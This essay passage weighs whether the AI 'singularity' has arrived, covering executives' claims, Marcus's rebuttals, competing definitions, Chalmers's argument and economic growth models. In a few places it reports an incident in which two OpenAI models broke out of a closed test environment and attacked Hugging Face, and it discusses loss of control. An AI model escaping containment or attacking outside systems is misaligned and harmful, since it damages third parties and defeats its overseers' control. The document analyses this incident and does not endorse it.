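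Altman had made much the same claim a year earlier, in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and he expected people to get used to each new wonder so quickly that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He thought the 2030s would probably be wildly different from any earlier time, but perhaps not wildly different "in the most important ways", since people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Readers can't check either prediction because Altman did not say which differences matter.

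Elon Musk has applied the word "singularity" to several things. In January 2026 he said that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he described, according to LaPresse (2026), as a point of no return at which AI surpasses human intelligence. A few weeks later, Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that he was calling a new social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity. In July he wrote "We are in the Singularity" under a post about recent advances, including an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a closed environment during a test of their abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

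Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In May he ended a Google product launch by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that to him the word "means the era that we're in", which is hard to reconcile with being only in its foothills. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) adds that he deliberately chose "a little bit provocative" language to make governments and economists prepare. At Stanford in June, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), he said that in ten years people would realise where they had been standing.

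In an interview that came out shortly before Altman's podcast, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that people who theorise about the singularity or machine consciousness often do so to seem cleverer than everyone else, according to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026). Yet in September he declared that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had achieved AGI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted this as his third such declaration. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he did not mention that test in September.

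### Marcus tries the definitions one at a time

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in July with *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of the executives had defined the term, so he went through the available meanings and found that the world of 2026 met none of them.

He began by arguing that two expected consequences of a singularity have not appeared. Employers who had boasted of replacing staff are quietly hiring again, which they would not do if AI could do everyone's work, and the age of abundance that Musk promises has not arrived. Both observations are fair, but they count only against definitions of the singularity that include an economic transformation. A machine could far exceed human intelligence for some time before it changed employment or prices.

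Marcus argued that people have not lost control, because they can still switch the systems off. A person at OpenAI started the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and the company was running it without its ordinary safeguards. Others who looked at the incident mostly agree with him. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech said that a singularity would also require an AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task that people had given them, he said, and OpenAI could shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor of communications systems, blamed the incident on poor network security in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

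Marcus easily ruled out Kurzweil's version, in which people merge with machines through brain implants, because that has plainly not happened. He was much briefer about the idea that the future has become impossible to foresee. He doubted it and cited a post by an entrepreneur, but the evidence is least clear for this meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, for instance, were off by almost five years in a forecast about a hard programming benchmark. The claim that people can still see ahead therefore needs an argument, although one bad forecast does not show a general limit to foresight.

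That left Good's ultraintelligent machine, which outdoes the cleverest person at everything. Marcus called the idea that AI had reached this point laughable. He had bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, on ten tasks that an AI as good as the best people should manage. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, laughing at the right moments in a film, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. By his count, current AI could do at most two.

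That count is from July. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* recounts OpenAI's announcement in September that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That news prompted the warning from Meta's chief AI officer, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, that "superintelligence is arriving". Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but it would be odd to deny that these discoveries are of that calibre. They have no bearing on the screenplay or the film, however, and Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so Marcus's verdict on that definition stands for now.

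### Five meanings and three imaginary worlds

Kurzweil's own definition shows the difficulty. As Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes it, the singularity is a future period in which technological change is "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". The definition gives no speed that would be rapid enough, no measure of depth, and no way to tell soon afterwards whether a change is irreversible. Other writers have made the idea more definite in at least five ways:

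- A limit to prediction. Minds greater than human ones will shape events, so people cannot foresee what happens after some point. Vinge gave the idea this form.
- Accelerating change. Technology as a whole develops faster and faster until it transforms daily life. This is closest to Kurzweil's curves.
- An intelligence explosion. Machines design better machines, as Good described, until they are far beyond people.
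- Loss of control. Technology develops in ways that people can no longer stop or direct.
- Merger. People join their brains to computers and become much more intelligent themselves.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas of the singularity in a 2007 essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*. He thought that modest versions of them could support one another but that bold versions contradict one another. If technology keeps to a smooth curve, a forecaster can say roughly what computers will be able to do in 2099, which would be impossible if superhuman minds put the future beyond human foresight. And if those minds speed up their own development, progress will leave the curve that people extrapolated from the years when humans did the research. Someone who cites Kurzweil for the date, Vinge for the unpredictability and Good for the mechanism is therefore combining three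 theories whose strong forms cannot all be right.

Anders Sandberg's review of the mathematical models lists nine meanings of "singularity". One, which he takes partly from Theodore Modis, is the point on an S-curve where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, though the word usually refers to the acceleration itself.

A singularity could occur under some of the five meanings but not others, as three imaginary worlds show. In the first, AI systems inside one company take over its research and within a year far surpass every human expert, but the company keeps them under control and releases nothing. In the second, surgeons fit slightly better brain implants every year for a century, and people become far more intelligent, but no machine ever improves itself. In the third, a self-copying program no cleverer than today's spreads to so many computers that nobody can get rid of it.

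| Meaning | Secret explosion | Slow merger | Runaway program | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit to prediction | yes | no | no | unclear |
| Accelerating change in daily life | no | no | no | not in output or productivity |
| Intelligence explosion | yes | no | no | some feedback, no proven runaway |
| Loss of control | no | no | yes | local failures only |
| Merger of people and machines | no | yes | no | no |

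Each imaginary world contains a singularity under one meaning of the word and lacks one under another, although nobody in these examples disagrees about the facts. Much of the argument over Altman's remark is like this. He and Marcus agree much more about what AI can do than their conclusions suggest, and Altman concedes in his essay that robots are not walking the streets and that people still die of disease.

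The meanings share some common ground. Hoque notes in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* that Vinge feared machines would leave people behind while Kurzweil hopes people will merge with them, but that both expected an intelligence greater than ours to arrive and then speed up progress. This gives a workable two-part test for Altman's claim. AI in late 2026 passes the first part in some fields and fails it in others. On the second part, the public evidence shows a speed-up of perhaps 1.4 to 2 times at one company. The test still leaves out the merely runaway program. It also leaves out von Neumann's remark, because Ulam's account of it mentions no intelligent machines.

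### A curve with no special point

Suppose that everyone settled on accelerating change as the meaning. It would still be hard to say when the singularity had arrived, because every part of an exponential curve has the same shape as every other part. If a quantity doubles every T years, its size at time t is 2^(t/T). At a time s years later it is

2^((t+s)/T) = 2^(s/T) × 2^(t/T).

The later stretch of the curve is the earlier one multiplied by a constant, so anyone who rescaled the vertical axis to match could not tell which stretch was which.

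The apparent knee of the curve therefore moves with the end of the chart, as it does on Kurzweil's. At the current doubling time, a linear chart of METR's time horizons that ends today seems to take off about seven months ago, two doublings before the end. If growth continues at the same rate, a chart drawn next year will also seem to take off about seven months before its end. The writer Kevin Kelly concluded in his 2006 essay that a singularity read off such a curve is always near and never arrives.

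Altman accepts the mathematics, writing that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". The neuroscientist Anil Seth made almost the same point to Live Science but drew the opposite lesson, that it is a very bad idea to treat the feeling of being at a critical point as evidence of one. Seth is right about the inference, because if people would have the same feeling everywhere on the curve, having it in 2026 is not evidence that 2026 is a critical point.

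Kelly's argument has less force against a change in the growth rate. If the doubling time falls from two years to one, a logarithmic chart shows a bend at that date, whatever the scale. A forecaster can therefore define a singularity as a large and lasting fall in some doubling time. METR's finding that Anthropic's capability scores began to rise about 1.9 times as fast in October 2025 is the right type of evidence, though nobody has said how large the change would have to be. The argument has no force against a hyperbola, which has a special date. Von Foerster and his students fitted a hyperbola to world population, and their forecast proved wrong.

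### What changes abruptly when water boils

A defender of the forecast can also accept that the curve has no special point but argue that the world will still change abruptly at some point along it. Water in a pan on a stove heats steadily, and you couldn't tell from the rise in temperature alone that it will boil at 100 °C at sea level. Sandberg includes such a "phase transition", a shift to a new form of organisation, among his nine meanings.

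The comparison works in physics because temperature and density are separate quantities. The cook raises the temperature smoothly, but the density changes abruptly, since steam takes up about 1,600 times as much room as the same mass of water. Physicists can measure both, so two people watching the same pan will agree on whether it has boiled.

Researchers have several good measures of the first kind for AI, including computing power, METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capability index, but they have not agreed on one of the second kind. World economic growth would be a natural choice, and it has not jumped. Another is the share of AI research that AI does by itself. At Anthropic, the share that Claude does from start to finish under supervision went from almost nothing to about a quarter within months, which looks fairly abrupt. But a share of work starts near zero and cannot pass 100 per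 cent, so it rises steeply at some stage whenever a machine takes over a job, even one whose automation changed nobody's life very much. A jump in the share would therefore show that the work had been automated, but not what effects followed.

Altman's "gentle singularity" is a coherent idea, because a gradual change can still be a change in kind, with an end thoroughly different from the beginning. Water, for example, does not boil at pressures above about 218 atmospheres. As it gets hotter, it passes from a dense liquid to a thin gas without any moment at which one becomes the other. However, physicists can show that the water has changed by measuring its density at the start and at the end, and Altman has not named the quantity that is supposed to differ between 2020 and 2040.

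### Whether intelligence is a ladder

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, think the confusion starts earlier, with the idea of AI overtaking people. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes them as writing that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". In their view, AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, so the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. They suggest that people imagine a ladder because AI systems talk like people, which also makes a security failure like the Hugging Face attack seem like an awakening. Their article on the university's website, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), adds that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter.

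Test results confirm this unevenness. In late July the best model scored 30.2 per cent on the latest ARC-AGI test, a set of visual puzzles that require working out new rules, while people generally score close to 100. That same summer, AI was solving problems that had defeated mathematicians.

If there is no common scale, Musk's claim that "AI has surpassed human intelligence" is neither true nor false. But some comparisons don't need a scale. If Anna is better at chess and Ben is better at cooking, neither ranks above the other overall. If Anna is better at everything, she ranks above Ben, and nobody has to weigh chess against cooking. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine this way, as one that outdoes people at every intellectual activity. Riemer and Peter's point therefore makes his definition very hard to meet, since a machine with a single lasting weakness would fail it, but it does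 not make the definition meaningless.

A feedback loop does not need general superiority either. David Chalmers anticipated the objection in his 2010 paper and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". The loop requires only an ability that includes being good at making systems with more of that ability, such as skill at AI research. Other useful abilities will also increase if they tend to rise with it. The ladder objection is therefore strong against claims that AI has already overtaken humanity, but much weaker against the forecast of an intelligence explosion. It does suggest that any such explosion would be uneven, with AI surpassing humans at research well before it surpasses them at common sense.

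### Crossing an event horizon without noticing

Altman and Musk both used the phrase "event horizon", the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Business Insider, in remarks reported by The Week, that someone who falls into a black hole may cross the horizon and be cut off from the rest of the universe forever while everything still seems the same as before. People might enter the singularity in the same way. Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compared current AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because it does not keep learning from its work.

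The comparison with an event horizon is a good answer to anyone who says there can't be a singularity because life feels normal. It doesn't support the claim that one has begun, since life would feel normal either way. An event horizon is also easy to define, even though it is hard to notice. A physicist can calculate its position from the mass of the black hole (about three kilometres from the centre for one as heavy as the sun), but nobody has an equivalent formula for AI.

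The closest substitute is to ask whether people could still turn back. Marcus says that they could and that only greed stops them. Vinge would have answered that this is the problem, because he expected competition between companies and countries to undo any decision to stop. The two men could agree that every computer has an off switch and still disagree about whether humanity has passed a point of no return, because a switch offers little protection if nobody will ever agree to use it. The dispute is about politics more than technology, and only a serious attempt to stop or slow down would settle it.

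Altman and Musk do not seem to believe that the point has passed. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to work for international agreements. Telling the Future records that Altman supported the proposal and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Supporting a slowdown would make little sense if nobody could bring one about.

### Attempts to make the forecast testable

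Chalmers's argument shows how much of the forecast survives without the disputed word. He calls a machine of at least human-level intelligence AI, one more intelligent than any human AI+, and one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse AI++. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
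4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualified every line of his argument with the condition that nothing, such as a war or a ban, prevents what it predicts. He used "before long" and "before too long" to mean within centuries, and "soon after" to mean within decades.

A critic now has to reject a particular premise. Chalmers supported the first by arguing that unguided evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to as well, and that the brain is a physical system that people could in principle imitate on a computer. The second premise requires the first AI to come from an "extendible" method, his term for one that its users can easily improve. Human reproduction makes intelligent beings but is not extendible, because parents can't produce a cleverer child by trying harder. The third premise is Good's loop, and whether it holds depends on how quickly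 research gets harder.

The methods behind current AI are clearly extendible, since companies have improved their models for years by using more computing power and better training. The second premise therefore looks stronger than it did in 2010. But AI's uneven abilities don't fit Chalmers's treatment of AI and AI+ as successive stages, because systems that prove great theorems but fail at children's puzzles are beyond AI+ in some respects and short of AI in others. His argument gives good reason to expect something enormous eventually. It was not meant to supply a year, and the looseness of "soon after" does little to weaken it.

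Economists have proposed thresholds with numbers. Tom Davidson's definition of explosive growth, a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, is one that statisticians could confirm or rule out. The economist Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia prefers to look at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, because they should respond before the growth arrives. In the standard model,

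r = ρ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ measures people's impatience, and θ measures how strongly they want to even out their spending over time. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer more to attract their money. If θ is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds a point to the interest rate, which is the rule of thumb that Halperin gave Roytburg. Growth of 10 per cent a year, which some heads of AI companies have talked about, would put real rates near 10 per cent.

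Real rates have risen three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of that to spending on data centres. But the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases, and stayed lower for weeks. Investors evidently do not expect a singularity soon. Rates are useful evidence of what people with money at stake expect, but those people may be wrong about AI, and rates also move with government debt and the fear of recession. A growth threshold would also miss the secret explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) deals with this by treating an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion as separate events, and uses a century's progress in a decade as its yardstick for the acceleration.

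Tests based on tasks are the most concrete, but they vary widely in difficulty. Roytburg says the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet make "a well-educated adult" tangible. But hardly any well-educated adult could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and Marcus describes the list as a test of matching the best people. Huang's billion-dollar company would be easy to verify, but success might depend mostly on luck and marketing. Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from one music service to another, and it succeeded after he had supervised it for three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers nearly all non-physical work, is harder to meet by accident but needs a panel of experts to judge it. Seth adds that the standard for passing the Turing test shifts with what it takes to convince people.

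None of these tests is the definitive test for a singularity, but they are a large improvement on using the word without a test, because each could show that its proposer was wrong.

### What the vagueness refutes

Two different faults are called vagueness. One is a blurred boundary. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but some men are certainly bald. If the singularity were vague only in this way, its date would also be imprecise, perhaps by years, but the forecast could still clearly come true or fail. Hardly anyone would deny that a singularity had happened if by 2045 machines outdid every expert at every intellectual task and world output doubled each year, or claim that one had happened if machines still failed at children's puzzles and output grew by 3 per cent a year. The blurred boundary matters only for cases between these two, including the situation in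 2026.

The other fault, having several meanings at once, does far more damage to predicted dates. Kurzweil, for example, kept the date of 2045 even after he changed his description of what would happen then. A date is close to unfalsifiable when the meaning of the word attached to it can change. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's expectation that AI will probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 is about a defined event, so it could look plainly mistaken in thirteen months.

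Sceptics also need to say what would count as a singularity. Marcus's prediction that none will happen this decade is as hard to check as Altman's announcement until he says what he means by the term. To his credit, he has bet on a list of tasks.

The objection from vagueness therefore defeats the announcements of 2026 and most of the dates, but barely affects the arguments of Good and Chalmers. Of the claims it weakens without defeating, it most affects the claim that human life will change in kind and not only in degree. Without an agreed quantity to mark the change, as density does when water boils, "in kind" adds little that anyone could measure to "by a very large amount". A forecaster could drop the phrase "in kind" and still predict 30 per cent growth, or a machine that does better science than any scientist, and either prediction would be important if it came true.

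## The objection that capable machines need not change life quickly

Many economists and computer scientists accept that AI is improving fast but expect it to take decades to change how most people live. Firms, hospitals and governments would first have to build products around it, learn when to trust it and reorganise their work, and better AI would not necessarily speed this up. Even a machine that does better science than any scientist would not, by itself, make world output grow by 30 per cent a year.

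### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor gave this view its name in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they do not mean minor, since they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They mean that it will probably spread as those technologies did, through separate stages:

- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
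- Innovation turns the methods into products that people and firms can use.
- Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises. It may require new kinds of organisation, new habits and new laws.

Each stage is slowed by something different, and the step from a method to a useful product is slowed mainly by poor reliability. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan reported tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He measured reliability by whether an agent gets the same result every time, handles small changes, detects its own failures and avoids disastrous mistakes. An agent with a 70 per cent success rate might always complete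 the same 70 per cent of tasks, which a firm can use, or it might fail at any of them, which is far less useful.

Safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Such caution makes sense. The health software company Epic, for example, built a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis.

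The last stage, which Narayanan now calls adaptation, is the slowest. Factory owners first tried replacing the steam engine with electricity and leaving the rest of the factory as it was, which did not work. The benefits came when they laid out the whole factory around the assembly line, with power wherever a machine needed it, and changed how they hired and trained workers. That took about 40 years. Narayanan thinks the equivalent process for AI has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

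One weakness of the comparison with electricity is that AI can help firms adopt it. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's old systems and teach the staff to use it, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory. AI can do less about laws and liability, but those limits are partly a matter of choice. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years, no matter how good the drug's designer is. Yet the first covid vaccines went from design to authorisation in under a year, because governments paid companies to carry out steps in parallel that they normally take one at a time.

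Narayanan and Kapoor have also revised their argument. They had dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they accepted that it had a real cause. In the 1990s, people had to wait for computers and internet connections to become affordable, whereas AI companies can give a new ability to hundreds of millions of users at once. Narayanan and Kapoor still thought this had made diffusion only slightly faster, because people don't necessarily use what they have access to. Nearly a year after ChatGPT added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day.

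A footnote in the guide contains a bigger concession, that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan had made this qualification part of the main claim, which now holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He still argued that no laboratory milestone could put everyone out of work, because the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. The qualification matters more now that METR has found signs of AI speeding up research at Anthropic.

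The objection does not deny that life will change in kind. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the journalist Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still seems "pretty abnormal". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the blog oliviahelens, accepts that the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035 but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of that, because they mostly dispute that the change will come soon.

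### What two tasks can produce

Economists have a more exact version of the objection. Suppose a house takes 500 hours of design and paperwork and 500 hours of building work. A firm with 10,000 hours of labour a year can build ten houses a year. If AI does all the design and paperwork, the firm can spend all its hours on building and finish twenty. It can't finish more than that, however much better the AI gets at those tasks.

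In general, let h be the share of working time that goes on tasks AI can't do, and suppose that AI makes the other tasks s times as fast. Output then rises by a factor of

1/(h + (1 − h)/s),

which can never exceed 1/h. With h at one half and s at 100, the factor is 1.98. Doubling the speed of the AI again, to 200, raises output by only half a per cent, because design already takes up just 1 per cent of the firm's hours.

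This is a form of Baumol's effect, named after the economist William Baumol, who noticed that activities with the slowest productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of costs. As their share rises, overall growth slows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that this is why Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made full automation the condition for explosive growth.

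Narayanan applies the same reasoning to software. He estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and taking responsibility for it. If so, output would rise by at most half if coding took no time. But Thomas Kwa's estimate for coding agents suggests that the maximum gain is higher in AI research.

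The house example assumes that no amount of design can replace building work. In reality a firm might design houses that need less labour on site. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. A standard formula for output is

Y = [½A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

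where A is the amount of the automated task and B the amount of the human one. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of A × B.) The table keeps B at 1.

| Amount of the automated task | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

The human task puts a ceiling on output only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks, is below 1. A great deal therefore depends on σ, which nobody can work out from the machine's abilities.

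### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin came to a similar dilemma by considering demand, in *Singularity draft review* (2005), which he signed "John Q". He had waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to arrive by post from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to come by steamship, although he could download many other books in minutes. He argued that this was part of a wider pattern. Change seemed extraordinarily fast to people who worked with computers, but elsewhere it had "slowed to a crawl". The average American was spending more time in the car than a generation earlier, and in his view recent biotechnology had produced nothing to compare with penicillin or the Pill.

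A reader commented that publishing contracts, not ships, had caused the delay. Today Quiggin could have the book on a screen within a minute. Books have moved from the slow part of the economy to the fast part, while car journeys are still in the slow part.

Quiggin thought cheap computing could lead to either of two outcomes. Computers might go on doing much the same things at almost no cost, and so gradually stop contributing to growth. Or digital methods might replace older ones in one activity after another, as they had in photography and music, and each activity would then improve at the pace of computing. He estimated that technical progress in communications jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990.

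The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning how much more of it people buy as it gets cheaper. When the price halves, computing's share of spending rises if people buy more than twice as much and falls if they buy less than that. A sector adds to growth roughly in proportion to its share of the economy. One that makes up 3 per cent of the economy and grows by 40 per cent a year adds 1.2 percentage points to growth, while one that makes up 30 per cent and grows at the same rate adds 12. Only an elasticity very close to one would keep growth steady at around 3 per cent, which is why Quiggin called the result a knife-edge.

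He judged that the elasticity was slightly above one and the singularity was not near. But he would not rule out very rapid growth, and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for. In October 2026 he republished the review as *The Singularity has been postponed*, because he thought it already contained the analysis that economists now needed for AI. The new subtitle compares superhuman AI with fusion power, which is always 20 years away. This comparison is more dismissive than the review itself, and AI's mathematical discoveries this year count against it. The argument about elasticity does not depend on the comparison, since it allows for computers of any ability.

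### Nordhaus's tests and their update

William Nordhaus of Yale, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2018, tried to find out from economic data which way the fork was leading. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a draft of an article he published in 2021, defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. He began from the observation that "the economy does not run on bits alone", because production also needs labour, energy and materials. His model works like this:

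1. Firms produce output with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. Information capital becomes steadily more productive.
2. If σ is above 1, firms depend on it more and more, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100 per cent.
3. Output is then nearly proportional to effective information capital. Since firms invest part of that output in more information capital, growth keeps speeding up.

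In a simulation with σ at 1.25 and information capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soared, even though workers' share of income fell almost to zero. As in Kurzweil's equations, output remained finite at every date.

Nordhaus then listed signs that the American economy should show if it were on this path. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now follows some of them in *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of twelve indicators that it updates every month.

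| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 for capital and labour | unclear, close to 1 | dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | no | neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | yes, slowly | strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | no | dropped, could go either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | yes, slowly | one strong, two mild |
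| Statistics miss fast productivity growth | no | dropped, hard to measure |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line and found that they would not reach the level at which growth takes off for 80 years or more. That is probably too cautious, since the process speeds up in his own model. It is harder to dismiss his finding that seventy years of rapid progress in computing did not speed up productivity growth in the rest of the economy. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014, yet American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and was only about 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014.

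The Stanford lab counted two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. Both strong indicators are shares that have kept rising at their old pace. They can still count as strong because the lab compares each indicator with the level its trend had reached in 2010, so they are weaker evidence than the label suggests. Growth in output, output per hour and total factor productivity would show a transformation most directly, and all three are neutral. These results favour Narayanan and Kapoor for now, though the figures would show a sudden change only once it was under way.

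### Hotz on boats, chips and barnacles

George Hotz, whose company comma makes driver-assistance hardware, draws on that experience in his blog post *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), which attacks a scenario that includes data centres at sea. He raises practical problems such as barnacles, suppliers sending the wrong part, components failing after 20 minutes and chips warping in the soldering oven. People can manage all these problems, he argues, but human speed is usually not what delays the work. A boat from China takes three weeks whoever gives the orders, and a chip takes three months to make with little human involvement.

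Hotz is right that intelligence cannot shorten every step. But a delay does not limit quantity. A factory that starts a million chips a month still finishes a million a month, even if each one takes three months. If that three-month delay were the only obstacle, companies could also produce four generations of chips a year, far more than they do now. The years it takes to build another chip factory restrict quantity much more. Hotz's point about unforeseen failures is also sound, because engineers often discover them only by building the thing. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, raises the same problem for self-driving cars, whose failures have to occur on real roads before anyone can learn from them.

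*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts a similar idea into a growth model. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, the economy needs human workers however much computing it has. If computing is limited, a task that is very expensive to automate has the same effect. The model assumes that such tasks exist, which is the point in dispute. Hotz thinks that machines, or some hybrid, will probably succeed humanity in the long run, so he too objects mainly to the speed.

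### What if AI takes over the remaining tasks?

The bottleneck argument assumes that the human share of work is fixed, but AI could take over the slow tasks as well. The ceiling in the two-task example was 1/h. If h falls from one half to a tenth, the ceiling rises from 2 to 10. At a hundredth it is 100, and at zero there is no ceiling. Nordhaus illustrated the last step with aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot and going from one to none makes it infinite.

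How quickly the ceiling rises then depends on how quickly h falls. For the ceiling to rise by 30 per cent a year, the rate Tom Davidson calls explosive, h has to shrink by 23 per cent a year. After nine years of this, AI would be doing about nine-tenths of the work people do now. That would be very fast by the standards of electricity, but it is not absurd for a technology that improves as quickly as AI.

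Some formal models support this reply. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the spread of automation outweighs Baumol's effect even when tasks are poor substitutes, because the machines' productivity at the next task to be automated keeps pace with their productivity at the rest. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. It also cites Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's finding that slowly improving labour holds growth back when σ is below 1. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how quickly AI reaches the hard tasks, and no model can establish which assumption is right.

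Sceptics can answer that people keep inventing new work. By the time AI has learned today's jobs, there may be new ones that only people can do, as has happened with every earlier wave of automation. Nordhaus thought superintelligent machines would be different because they could also automate the work of automation, and so automate tasks faster than new ones appear. He called this idea highly speculative, and it requires machines that can learn a new job about as soon as it appears.

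Physical work may not be as slow to change as Hotz suggests, either. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, doubling about every three years. They add that factories, buildings and machines could multiply quickly even if Baumol's effect held down measured GDP. Farming, for example, is a small part of the American economy today because it became so productive. Tracking only GDP could therefore understate a physical transformation.

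### Adoption, productivity and jobs

The case for rapid change also draws on how quickly people have taken up AI. When Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and his colleagues surveyed Americans in August 2024, they found that generative AI had spread faster than either the personal computer or the internet at the same stage, although at work it had spread only as fast as the computer. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites later figures from Bick's tracker, which put the share of American workers using it in their jobs at 31 per cent in November 2024 and 41 per cent twelve months later. That ten-point rise supports the view that the technology is spreading unusually fast.

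Survey data on how much people use AI support Narayanan and Kapoor. About 13 per cent of working-age adults used AI every day, according to Bick. In the 2024 survey, 40 per cent of adults had used it, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, it would have raised productivity by less than one per cent. People could try AI much sooner than they could try a computer because it needed no new equipment, but that does not mean firms reorganised around it. These surveys were too early to cover the far more capable agents of 2026.

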